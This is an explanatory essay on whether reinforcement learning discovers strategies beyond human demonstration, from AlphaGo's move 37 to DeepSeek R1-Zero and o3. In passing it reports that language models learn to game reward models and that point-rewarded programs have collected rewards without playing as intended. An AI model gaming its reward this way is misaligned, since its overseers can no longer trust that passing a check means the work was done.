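# Does reinforcement learning discover strategies that humans could not demonstrate?

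## The claim and what would count as discovery

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The main alternative is imitation, in which people record how they do the task and the system learns to reproduce the record. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn first by imitation. In this initial stage, called pretraining, they learn to predict the next word in text that people wrote. Since late 2024, developers have added a long stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. Researchers had already claimed that game-playing programs trained by reinforcement learning can find ways of solving problems that no person could have shown them, and the same claim is now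 made about language models.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave the claim its best-known wording in early 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek published the training method of its reasoning model R1. He wrote that there are two major kinds of learning, imitation and trial and error, and that almost every shocking result of deep learning has come from trial and error. His newest example was the way reasoning models re-examine assumptions and switch approaches in the text they write before answering. "The human would never know to correctly annotate these kinds of solving strategies," he wrote, in a post that Fridman reads aloud in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*. In another post from early 2025, Karpathy discussed move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go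 champion Lee Sedol and which commentators at first took for a mistake. He used "move 37" as a general term for an action that surprises experts and turns out to be brilliant, and wrote, "You can't get there by expert imitation."

David Silver, a leading developer of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a similar argument in *The Era of Experience* (2025), which is an excerpt from a forthcoming MIT Press book, according to *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025). They wrote that imitation alone "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important fields, because human records do not contain new theorems and technologies. A looser version of the idea appears in the forum post *What was so great about Move 37?*, where the poster admits to using the move as shorthand for a "secret sauce" in reinforcement learning that imitation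 could never replicate, while knowing almost nothing about Go.

### The argument

Taken out of the posts and essays, the reasoning runs:

1. Human demonstrators can show a model only what they can do and put into words.
2. A reward requires no demonstration. It requires only a check of the result.
3. Training on the reward raises the probability of whatever passes the check, whether or not a person could have written it.
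4. So training on the reward can take a model to strategies that no demonstrator could have shown it.

The conclusion is about what can happen. Whether it has happened in a given model is a separate empirical question, and enthusiasts easily confuse the two.

The first premise is also less secure than it looks. A model that imitates millions of people may do better than any of them by averaging out their errors or combining different people's techniques. Silver and Sutton's "likely" allows for this possibility.

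Karpathy's own version of the premise is different, and harder to dismiss. In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* (2025), a video lecture, he uses a school problem in which Emily buys three apples and two oranges for $13, each orange costs $2, and the student must find the price of an apple. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and can do only a small and roughly fixed amount of computation for each. If its reply opens with "$3", it has to do all the arithmetic in a single token. If it first works out 4 for the oranges, then 9 for the apples, then 3, it can spread the arithmetic over many tokens. Annotators can learn to write solutions this way, and Karpathy says that OpenAI has people who make sure of it. But an annotator who could write a terse calculation, an equation, or a version that talks the problem through still doesn't know which would most reliably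 get this model to the right answer. A step that is trivial for a person may be too big for the model, and a step that the person carefully spells out may be a waste of tokens.

An annotator could test which style produces the most correct answers, but this would be trial and error, with the human only running the trials and recording the results.

### From demonstrations to rewards

For language models, training by imitation after pretraining is usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It uses demonstrations, which are worked examples made by a person or another model. For each token in a demonstration, SFT raises the probability that the model will produce that token after the ones before it.

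Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* illustrates a well-known weakness of the method with a racing game. Stéphane Ross recorded himself driving a kart round a track and trained a neural network to press the buttons he would have pressed. The kart stayed on the track for a few seconds, then drifted to the side and fell off. A good driver stays near the middle, so his recordings contain few examples of getting back there, and the network's small errors soon took it to places for which it had no examples. Written mathematics has the same gap, because textbook authors print the approach that worked and leave out the ones that failed. In his December 2025 review of the year, Karpathy wrote that nobody knew what the best recoveries from mistakes would look like for a model.

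The same review, which Willison (2025) excerpts, calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the major new stage of that year's training. RLVR replaces the worked example with a problem and an automatic check. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka (2025) explains that "verifiable" means a deterministic procedure can label an answer correct or incorrect, for example by comparing a number with the known result or running code against tests. Karpathy's lecture illustrates why the check has to be automatic. With a thousand updates, a thousand problems per update and a thousand attempts per problem, a human grader would have to make a billion judgements.

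A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used for R1.

1. The model samples a group of rollouts, that is, complete attempts at the same problem. Each contains a chain of thought (the text between the question and the final answer). Chance enters at every token, so the attempts differ.
2. The checker gives each rollout a reward r, for instance 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
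3. The algorithm computes the mean m and the standard deviation s of the group's rewards, and gives each rollout an "advantage" A = (r − m)/s.
4. The algorithm changes the model's weights so that the tokens of a rollout with positive A become more probable in their context, and those of a rollout with negative A less probable, in proportion to the size of A. A cap limits how far one update can shift a probability, and many versions add a penalty for straying from the starting model.

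In Karpathy's sketch of the process, four of fifteen attempts succeed. The mean reward m is then about 0.27 and the standard deviation s about 0.44, so each correct rollout has an advantage of roughly +1.66 and each wrong one roughly −0.60. A lone success among fifteen would have an advantage of +3.74, so a correct rollout is reinforced more strongly when success is rarer. Nobody supplies a solution at any point. Raschka recounts that DeepSeek ran this kind of training directly on its pretrained V3 model, with no supervised fine-tuning in between, and called the result R1-Zero.

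### What the argument leaves unstated

The procedure can carry a model past its demonstrators only under certain conditions, the first of which is that some rollout finds the strategy. If all fifteen attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Random guessing would not get far. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI and a guest on the Lex Fridman Podcast, puts a typical model's vocabulary at about 200,000 tokens, which gives about 10^53 possible strings of only ten tokens. Pretraining makes the search feasible because it has already concentrated the model's guesses on a small share of those strings. Lambert points out that even very bad models get some mathematics problems right some of the time, and that a little of this training raises the school-mathematics scores of a model 600 times smaller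 than DeepSeek's.

The lucky attempt need not come from the starting model, though. Each update changes what the model is likely to try next, so a strategy that the starting model would almost never try may become likely enough to be found halfway through training, provided that some intermediate step towards it also earns reward.

The check must also be sound. A checker of final answers verifies only the answer, so a rollout in which two mistakes cancel out earns as much reward as one with no mistakes. The problem is worse outside mathematics and code. In August 2024 Karpathy complained, in remarks that Willison reproduces, about the reward models then in general use, which are networks trained to predict what human raters will like. He called them "just a vibe check" that a language model quickly learns to game, and asked how anyone would give an objective reward for a joke. In a later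 post, also on Willison's site, he credits the dramatic progress of coding models partly to rewards that a machine can verify. But The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning* suggests that he still regards the problem of well-defined success criteria as unsolved.

Finally, training must credit the steps that made an attempt succeed. Basic GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, so a correct attempt that includes two failed approaches reinforces those too. The useful steps stand out only over many rollouts. If a phrase appears in the same share of correct and incorrect attempts, the upward and downward pushes on its probability cancel; if it appears mostly in correct ones, its probability rises. This can fail when few attempts succeed or when a useless habit happens to accompany the successes.

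The first of these conditions has a standard measure. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model has a probability p = 1/1,000 of solving a problem on each attempt. Its pass@1, or ordinary accuracy, is 0.1%. A GRPO group of 16 rollouts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance, and 5,000 have a 99.3% chance. The model appears unable to solve the problem if we measure only accuracy, even though a few thousand samples will nearly always include a correct solution. An accessible solution is a correct output that is probable enough to appear within a stated number of samples. The number has to be stated because a language model gives practically every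 string a probability above zero, so it could produce almost anything with unlimited attempts.

### What "could not demonstrate" can mean

A strategy is a general way of approaching a class of problems, not a single answer or wording. Humans might be unable to demonstrate a strategy in at least three senses, and some would be much stronger evidence of discovery than others.

The strategy may be one that people use, or could use, but that nobody has written down in a form a model could imitate. Karpathy's favourite example seems to be of this kind. In the lecture he says that a model that backtracks and rechecks is rediscovering what happens in a person's head, not what the person writes on paper. If so, a company could have paid mathematicians to think aloud and trained a model on the transcripts, but habit and expense prevented it.

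In a stronger sense, a strategy counts as discovered if experts could not supply it but can follow it once they see it. Move 37 fits this sense on the usual account, as would a proof that no specialist had found but any of them could check. Part of Karpathy's argument about annotators fits too, since an annotator can read all the candidate solutions and still be unable to tell which one suits the model. People who ask for a "move 37" from language models generally have this sense in mind. In early 2025, Lambert thought that none had appeared yet and that a scientific discovery would qualify. Dylan Patel, the podcast's other guest, expected one to come from robotics or from models that operate computers.

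In the strongest sense of discovery, humans can neither produce the strategy nor follow it. Karpathy also speculates that a model free to depart from English might drift into a language of its own that is better for thinking. When nobody can follow the reasoning, the results are the only evidence for it, so it is hard to tell a real strategy from noise that happens to precede a correct answer.

The claim is about where a strategy first comes from. Imitation can still pass it on afterwards. Once one model writes the strategy out, developers can train another on the text, a practice known as distillation.

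### New to whom?

All of those senses use humans as the point of comparison. Much of the dispute over language models instead uses the base model, meaning the model before the reinforcement learning in question, whether it was only pretrained or also fine-tuned. A strategy can be new relative to humans but not to the base model, or the reverse.

| | The base model could already produce it | The base model could not, in any practical number of samples |
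|---|---|---|
| **Known to humans** | Working out the price of Emily's apples, which a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, managed every time Karpathy sampled it | Standard corner openings in Go, which DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached from random play, without human games |
| **New to humans** | Move 37, to which AlphaGo's model of human play gave about 1 chance in 10,000 | Corner openings that AlphaGo Zero came to prefer and that professionals had not known |

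Move 37 was, perhaps surprisingly, accessible. By the formula above, 10,000 draws from a model that gives a move 1 chance in 10,000 have a 63% chance of including it. But imitation gave the model no reason to choose the move. Much of the disagreement over RLVR is about whether picking out a rare action and making it dependable counts as discovery. Those who describe the training as reweighting, or sharpening, hold that it raises the probability of outputs the base model could already produce, which puts its results in the left-hand column. They can still accept that some of those results are new to humans. Conversely, a model may learn something that was wholly absent from its base model but that any schoolchild knows.

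AlphaGo Zero is in the right-hand column because its network started with random weights. Random play would produce a given ten-move opening about once in 10^25 games. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to return to that starting point. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes training with no pretraining and no human data to find "non-human strategies". Sequoia is an investor, and its description is more a statement of ambition than a result.

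For language models, the columns are harder to separate. If a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each step right one time in ten, it gets all ten right once in ten billion attempts. The model can already produce each step but will almost never produce the whole solution, so one could reasonably call what training adds either a new skill or an arrangement of old ones.

The two measures also require different evidence. Experts and a literature search can establish whether a proof is new to humans. Establishing whether it was new to the base model requires sampling that model many times on the same problem, which outsiders cannot do if a company keeps the base model private.

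## Games in which reinforcement learning found new play

Board games provide the best evidence that a program trained by reinforcement learning can find strategies that human experts had not shown it. Experts have recorded their games for centuries, so researchers can compare new play with theirs, and nobody disputes who won. The most famous example is AlphaGo's move 37, but AlphaGo had first learned from human games and also used a search procedure. How much reinforcement learning contributed to the move depends on how these parts worked together.

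### How AlphaGo chose move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to enclose more of the board than the other. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game. That allows some 10^360 sequences of moves, too many for any program to search completely. A program has to concentrate on a few moves in each position and judge who is ahead before the game ends. AlphaGo used neural networks for both tasks, and DeepMind trained them in stages.

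1. A policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server. Its favourite move matched the human's choice in 57% of positions outside its training data.
2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself. After each game the algorithm raised the probability of the winner's moves and lowered that of the loser's. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.
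3. The improved copy then played 30 million games against itself. DeepMind took one position from each game and trained a value network to predict the winner from it.

During a match, AlphaGo used a tree search to explore many continuations of the game. At each point in a continuation, the search followed the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move so far, combining the value network's estimates with the results of fast playouts. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often from the current position.

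P came from the imitation network. Although the self-play copy was the stronger player, the whole program played better when the imitation network suggested the moves. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because humans pick out a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. However, a value network based on the self-play copy's games judged positions better than one based on the imitation network's games. AlphaGo therefore relied largely on human games to select which moves to look at and largely on reinforcement learning to evaluate them.

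After the match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, Google wrote that move 37 "had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". The number comes from AlphaGo's model of human play. It estimates how often players like those in the training data would choose the move in that position, not how good the move was or how likely AlphaGo was to play it. The estimate may not be very accurate, because a model can be good at predicting the most popular move, which is what the 57% figure tests, and still be badly wrong about very rare ones.

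Under the formula for u, such a move can still be chosen, because a low probability from the model of human play delays the search from trying it but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the policy network gives an obvious move a probability of 0.5 and the strange move 0.0001. The bonus for the obvious move starts out 5,000 times as large, but it shrinks with every visit, and after 4,999 visits the two bonuses are equal. If the obvious move proves mediocre, the search tries the strange one sooner. A single visit produces an evaluation of the position that follows, and if that evaluation is high, the search returns to the move.

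Google gave the same estimate, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won. Since a human played that move, the estimate does not show that no human could have demonstrated move 37. It does suggest that a program trained only to imitate human games would hardly ever have played move 37.

### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, never saw a human game in training. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that starts with random weights and outputs both move probabilities p and a predicted result v. The program plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations of the tree search before each move. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

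l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and π is roughly the share of the search's visits each move received. The first term pulls the predicted result towards the actual one, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's. The last term only keeps the weights small.

If the network gives a move a probability of 1%, but the search examines what follows and gives the move 30% of its visits, training raises the 1% towards 30%. It does this whichever side wins, unlike a method that simply rewards the winner's moves. The next search starts from the better guess and can look further along the same line. A move the network would hardly ever have picked can therefore become routine without a human example and without waiting for a lucky game.

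After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind made a more informative comparison by training a second network with the same architecture to predict expert moves. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did and was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of starting to train. Silver and colleagues suggested that AlphaGo Zero "may be learning a strategy that is qualitatively different to human play".

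Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, went further and called the technique more powerful because it is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The ratings support a weaker claim, because a program that still used human games achieved most of the improvement over the version that beat Lee. That program, DeepMind's AlphaGo Master, used the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero but added human games and hand-designed features. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the version that beat Lee had 3,739 points and Master had 4,858. A larger AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 after 40 days of training and beat Master by 89 games to 11. Discarding human games may account for some of the last 327 points, but so may discarding the hand-designed features.

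AlphaGo Zero discovered by itself several common joseki, the standard sequences of corner moves that professionals study. After 10 hours of training, it favoured a weak corner move. After 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was one that professionals also play, but it later abandoned this for a variation they had not known. Only late in training did it learn ladders, long chains of forced captures that human beginners learn about almost at once.

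Much of the program's strength still depended on searching during the game. When AlphaGo Zero played the move its network gave the highest probability, without searching, its rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055. This is slightly below the rating, with search, of the original AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. Training had given the network a good player's intuition, and the superhuman play came from combining this with lookahead.

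*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, training a separate network for each game. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage can't have come from examining more positions.

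But much of what AlphaZero found in chess was familiar. It found all twelve of the openings most popular with human players and played them often during training. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the network's internal activity, although the network was not trained on human games. The knowledge also did not carry over between games. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

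More recently, reinforcement learning has worked in Stratego, a board wargame with a great deal of hidden information, since neither player can see the ranks of the other's pieces. Earlier projects with budgets in the millions of dollars had failed to match the best humans. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, report reaching a "vastly superhuman" level for a few thousand dollars.

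This result shows strength, which is only indirect evidence of new strategy. A program could beat every human by making fewer mistakes, without playing anything an expert would find strange. To find out whether its play is new, someone has to examine it.

### Whether experts can follow the new play

*How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, as saying after his 3–0 loss to AlphaGo Master in 2017 that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". If that truth were entirely beyond humans, they could learn nothing from the program's games. Two groups of researchers have tested whether humans can learn from them.

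Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract chess ideas from AlphaZero that humans did not have and then teach them to grandmasters. They treat a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they take a position and compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it judged worse. They then compute the simplest vector that scores at least as high on the preferred line as on the rejected ones at each step. (For a concept that AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the comparison runs the other way.)

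Most such vectors would describe things every chess player knows, so the researchers tested the candidates for novelty. They fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and measured how many independent directions the activity from each set occupied. In two late layers, the activity from AlphaZero's games occupied more. They kept only concepts containing information found in the activity from AlphaZero's games but not in the activity from the human games. The concepts also had to be teachable, so the researchers checked whether another network improved faster in relevant positions after seeing examples of the concept.

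In one example, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king. Most players would capture on that side of the board and press the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly regroups on the other side. The plan gives Black time to respond, but according to the researchers it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

Four grandmasters, among them former and current world champions, took part in the teaching experiment. They first solved a set of puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to positions illustrating the same concepts, and finally tried new puzzles. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier preprint of the study, give the scores:

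| | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster 1 | 0% | 42% |
| Grandmaster 2 | 33% | 58% |
| Grandmaster 3 | 25% | 42% |
| Grandmaster 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, and their average score rose from 24% to about 47%. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per round for the first three players and 16 for the last. If so, the players got five, three, two and one more puzzles right, gains small enough that luck could have played a large part. The score also measures agreement with AlphaZero's choice of move, so the study doesn't show whether the grandmasters would win more games.

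Before any teaching, three of the four grandmasters found between a quarter and two-fifths of the moves, so experts were able to find such moves but usually missed them. Schut and colleagues conjecture that strong players have fixed habits about which ideas apply in which positions, and that AlphaZero combines the ideas more freely. If they are right, much of what AlphaZero discovered was new uses for known ideas, which the grandmasters could follow once they had seen them.

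Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), studied 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They measured quality by using a superhuman Go program to compare each move's chances of winning with those of moves the program would have chosen. After superhuman programs arrived, human decisions improved significantly. Novel moves, meaning those that did not appear earlier in the record, became more common and more closely associated with good decisions.

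The timing does not prove that the programs were responsible, but another study of Korean players provides stronger evidence. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, players serving in the army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also reports that decision quality was fairly stable until a free program of this kind appeared in 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in under two years, with younger players gaining more.

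Copying could explain part of this. A professional who memorises a program's reply and plays it without understanding it would score well on quality, because a similar program does the scoring. The move would also count as novel the first time anyone used it. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match an algorithm's choices, which either copying or learning could produce. The chess experiment is better at separating the two, because its final puzzles were new to the players.

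Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024 and found only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in opening moves after the programs appeared. This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' results, because Beheim looked mainly at the first two moves, and the changes in joseki come later. But it is evidence against Ke Jie's stronger statement, and suggests that human players were already close to what the programs recommend, at least for the start of the game.

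### Where the method fell short

Learning from scratch works only if random play sometimes leads to something useful. In the computer game StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and they see only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals and colleagues, 2019) reports about 10^26 possible actions at each step. A player must make many preparations in a sensible order before an attack can succeed, and a random change to a working plan nearly always makes it worse.

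DeepMind's program AlphaStar began by imitating human replays of StarCraft II. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the training penalised AlphaStar for straying too far from the network trained by imitation and rewarded it for following build orders taken from human games. AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. This is a success for reinforcement learning, but human games guided the program's search for strategies.

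Self-play has a different weakness, which is that a program trains only on the positions that its own style of play produces. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that learned by self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was a poor Go player by ordinary standards. In its most effective attack, the opponent lets KataGo form a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not respond to the threat until it is too late to save the ring.

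The attack shows that a program can win nearly every game against normal opponents without a general ability to tell which groups of stones are safe. Reinforcement learning also discovered the attack itself, which no expert had supplied. Strong human players then learned it and used it to beat top programs without computer help.

The most instructive failure is in Nim, a much simpler game in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Charles Bouton published a complete winning rule in 1901. It uses the heap sizes written in binary, one above another. If every column contains an even number of 1s, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise that player can win by making the number of 1s in every column even on each turn.

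For instance, heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. The left and right columns each contain two 1s, but the middle column contains only one. Taking two counters from the heap of 3 changes 011 to 001, which gives every column an even number of 1s and leaves the opponent in a losing position.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games: A Challenge for Reinforcement Learning*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim. The programs could learn to play well on very small boards, but their progress deteriorated badly as the boards grew. Zhou and Riis attribute this to parity (whether a count is odd or even), which is hard for neural networks to learn from examples.

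Go is far harder than Nim to play perfectly, but partial knowledge of Go helps at every stage. Two Go positions that look alike usually have similar chances of winning, so a network that has seen one can make a reasonable guess about the other, and even a slightly better guess improves the next search. In Nim, removing a single counter from a lost position makes it a won one. A half-right impression of the rule is therefore almost useless, and on a large board the search cannot look far enough ahead to correct it. As a result, reinforcement learning struggled to find a strategy for Nim that a person can state in three sentences, demonstrate at will and teach to a child.

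### What games have that language-model training lacks

Several properties of Go and chess helped programs discover new play. Training a language model on problems with checkable answers shares only some of these properties.

| Property | Go and chess | Language-model training (RLVR) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | The program can compute the outcome of any move and rejects illegal ones | Nothing stops the model from writing a false step |
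| Cheap self-play | The program generates its own games, against an opponent of its own strength | Developers must supply problems, and a mathematics problem has no opponent |
| Few legal moves | About 35 in a chess position and 250 in a Go position | About 200,000 possible tokens at each point |
| Search | Lookahead improves on the network's choice, and training passes the improvement on | Usually none: the model writes whole attempts and the algorithm compares their rewards |
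| Sound win signal | The rules settle who won | The check is often exact for the final answer, but faulty reasoning can still pass |

Pretraining rules out nearly all of a language model's possible replies in practice, so their number is less of an obstacle than it would otherwise be. A 68-token reply has about as many possible versions as there are move sequences in a 150-move game of Go, and a chain of thought may run to thousands of tokens. Like AlphaStar and unlike AlphaGo Zero, a language model starts from human examples. These make the search manageable, but they may also determine what it explores.

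The loss of self-play matters more, partly because self-play produces games so easily. In three days, AlphaGo Zero played about forty times as many games as Beheim could collect from four centuries of human play. Self-play also keeps the difficulty right. When a program plays Go against itself, one side wins every game, however badly both play, so there is always a difference between winning and losing to learn from. GRPO doesn't guarantee such a difference, since all of a language model's attempts at a problem may fail. Developers can choose problems of suitable difficulty, but someone has to find them, and the model doesn't automatically get harder ones as it improves.

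AlphaGo Zero's search ran 1,600 simulations for every move and gave the network a corrected set of move probabilities to learn from. Basic GRPO has no search and gives the model only one score for a whole attempt. An improbable but excellent step can therefore become more probable only if the model happens to write it and then completes the rest of the solution correctly. In Go, the search could find the equivalent move and raise its probability even in a game that the program went on to lose.

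In Go, a program can earn the reward for winning only by winning the game, whereas programs rewarded with points have sometimes found ways to collect them without playing as intended. A check on a language model's final answer falls between these cases, because it can be exact and still reward a lucky guess.

These gaps can be avoided. With AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaProof, DeepMind turned problems in mathematics and programming into something close to a game, with exact rules and a search over possible steps. Ordinary RLVR lacks most of these features and relies on what the model learned in pretraining to produce attempts worth rewarding.

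## The case that language models discover ways of reasoning

People who think that language models discover ways of reasoning usually point first to DeepSeek's R1-Zero. As training went on, it wrote much longer answers, rechecked more of its own steps and dropped approaches that were failing, although its training included no worked examples of how to do any of this. Its score on a hard mathematics competition rose fivefold. R1-Zero made these changes without the search or self-play that helped AlphaGo Zero find new moves.

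The most defensible version of their view is that training discovers which steps a particular model should recheck, when it should abandon an approach and how long it should keep going. Karpathy argued that human annotators cannot demonstrate this, because they do not know what works for the model. If he is right, a model's way of reasoning could be new even if every part of it, such as checking or backtracking, is something mathematicians have always done.

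### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had only been pretrained. Besides the usual reward for correct results, they rewarded replies that put the reasoning between a pair of markers. They prompted the model to reason first and then answer, but deliberately left out any advice to reflect or to use a particular method, so that they could watch what developed.

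DeepSeek left human reasoning examples out of R1-Zero's training because it thought they might limit the model. It wrote that human answers "often omit critical reasoning components such as explicit reflection and verification steps". The results are only a weak test of this. DeepSeek trained another version on thousands of long worked examples, mostly written by models and edited by people, before applying reinforcement learning. That version scored 74.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, while R1-Zero scored 77.9%. After more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the finished R1 reached 79.8%. The examples were evidently unnecessary for a high score, but they did no lasting harm.

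V3-Base started at 15.6% on the same competition. The first version of the paper, from January 2025, reports an accuracy of 71.0% for R1-Zero after training, and the revised version reports 77.9%. Accuracy improved most on hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems graded from 1 to 5, it rose from about 55% to 90%.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, warns in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that a model may have memorised the answers to a fixed set of problems. The 2024 AIME took place before July 2024, when V3-Base's training data ends. DeepSeek removed text that shared a ten-word sequence with test questions, but Guo and colleagues admit that this would not catch paraphrases. On a Chinese olympiad held after the cut-off, R1-Zero scored 88.1%, compared with 43.2% for the ordinary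 chat model built on V3-Base, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the improvement.

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. Three experts listed ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and the model's use of them rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

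These counts are weaker evidence than they seem. A longer answer contains more of almost every word, and the list includes ordinary words such as "but" and "however", so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean that reflection takes up a larger share of the text. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an answer at about step 8,200, close to when the count of "wait" rose sharply, which may have contributed to the rise.

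The famous "aha moment" comes from an intermediate version of the model. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares both sides twice and gets

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0,

a fourth-degree equation with no obvious way forward. It later writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and goes back to the original equation. One way to finish is to treat the equation as a quadratic in a instead of a quartic in x. It then factors into (a − x² − x − 1)(a − x² + x) = 0, and the only valid solution is x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. That would be a real change of strategy. The published excerpt, however, shows the new attempt opening with the same squaring step, and ends before it is clear whether the model found anything new. It is good evidence that the model can abandon an attempt, but not that it had an insight.

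### What changed in peer review

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's paper in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek responded to the referees by toning down language that likened the model to a person and adding detail about training data and safety.

The claim about discovery also became more modest. The preprint presented the aha moment as a sign of the "power and beauty of reinforcement learning", with the model developing advanced strategies on its own when given the right incentives. The revised version attributes more of the ability to the base model. Its conclusion is that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard problems, a reliable checker and enough computation can unlock it.

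### How o3 checked its own programs

OpenAI made a similar claim about programming in February 2025. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two of its systems on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest that allows 50 submissions per problem. Both systems had gone through reinforcement learning, but engineers gave the earlier one, o1-ioi, an elaborate procedure for choosing what to submit:

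1. o1-ioi writes 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem.
2. It also writes programs that generate random test inputs, and others that reject invalid inputs, until it has 256 tests.
3. The procedure groups candidates that give identical outputs on every test.
4. It ranks the groups with a learned score and with penalties for failed tests, then submits programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest part.

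The later system, o3, had no such procedure. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that tried every possibility, which was too slow to submit but simple enough to trust. It then ran both programs on small random inputs, where a mismatch would expose a bug. In the published example, the inputs are strings of at most four letters.

| System | How it chose its submissions | Submissions allowed per problem | Score out of 600 |
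|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 on average |
| o1-ioi | The engineers' procedure | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3 | The 50 attempts, out of 1,024, that used the most computation | 50 | 396 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. OpenAI concludes that techniques emerging during o3's training made the hand-built procedure unnecessary. The scores cannot show how much the brute-force checks contributed, because o3 was also trained with more reinforcement learning and on more recent data than o1-ioi.

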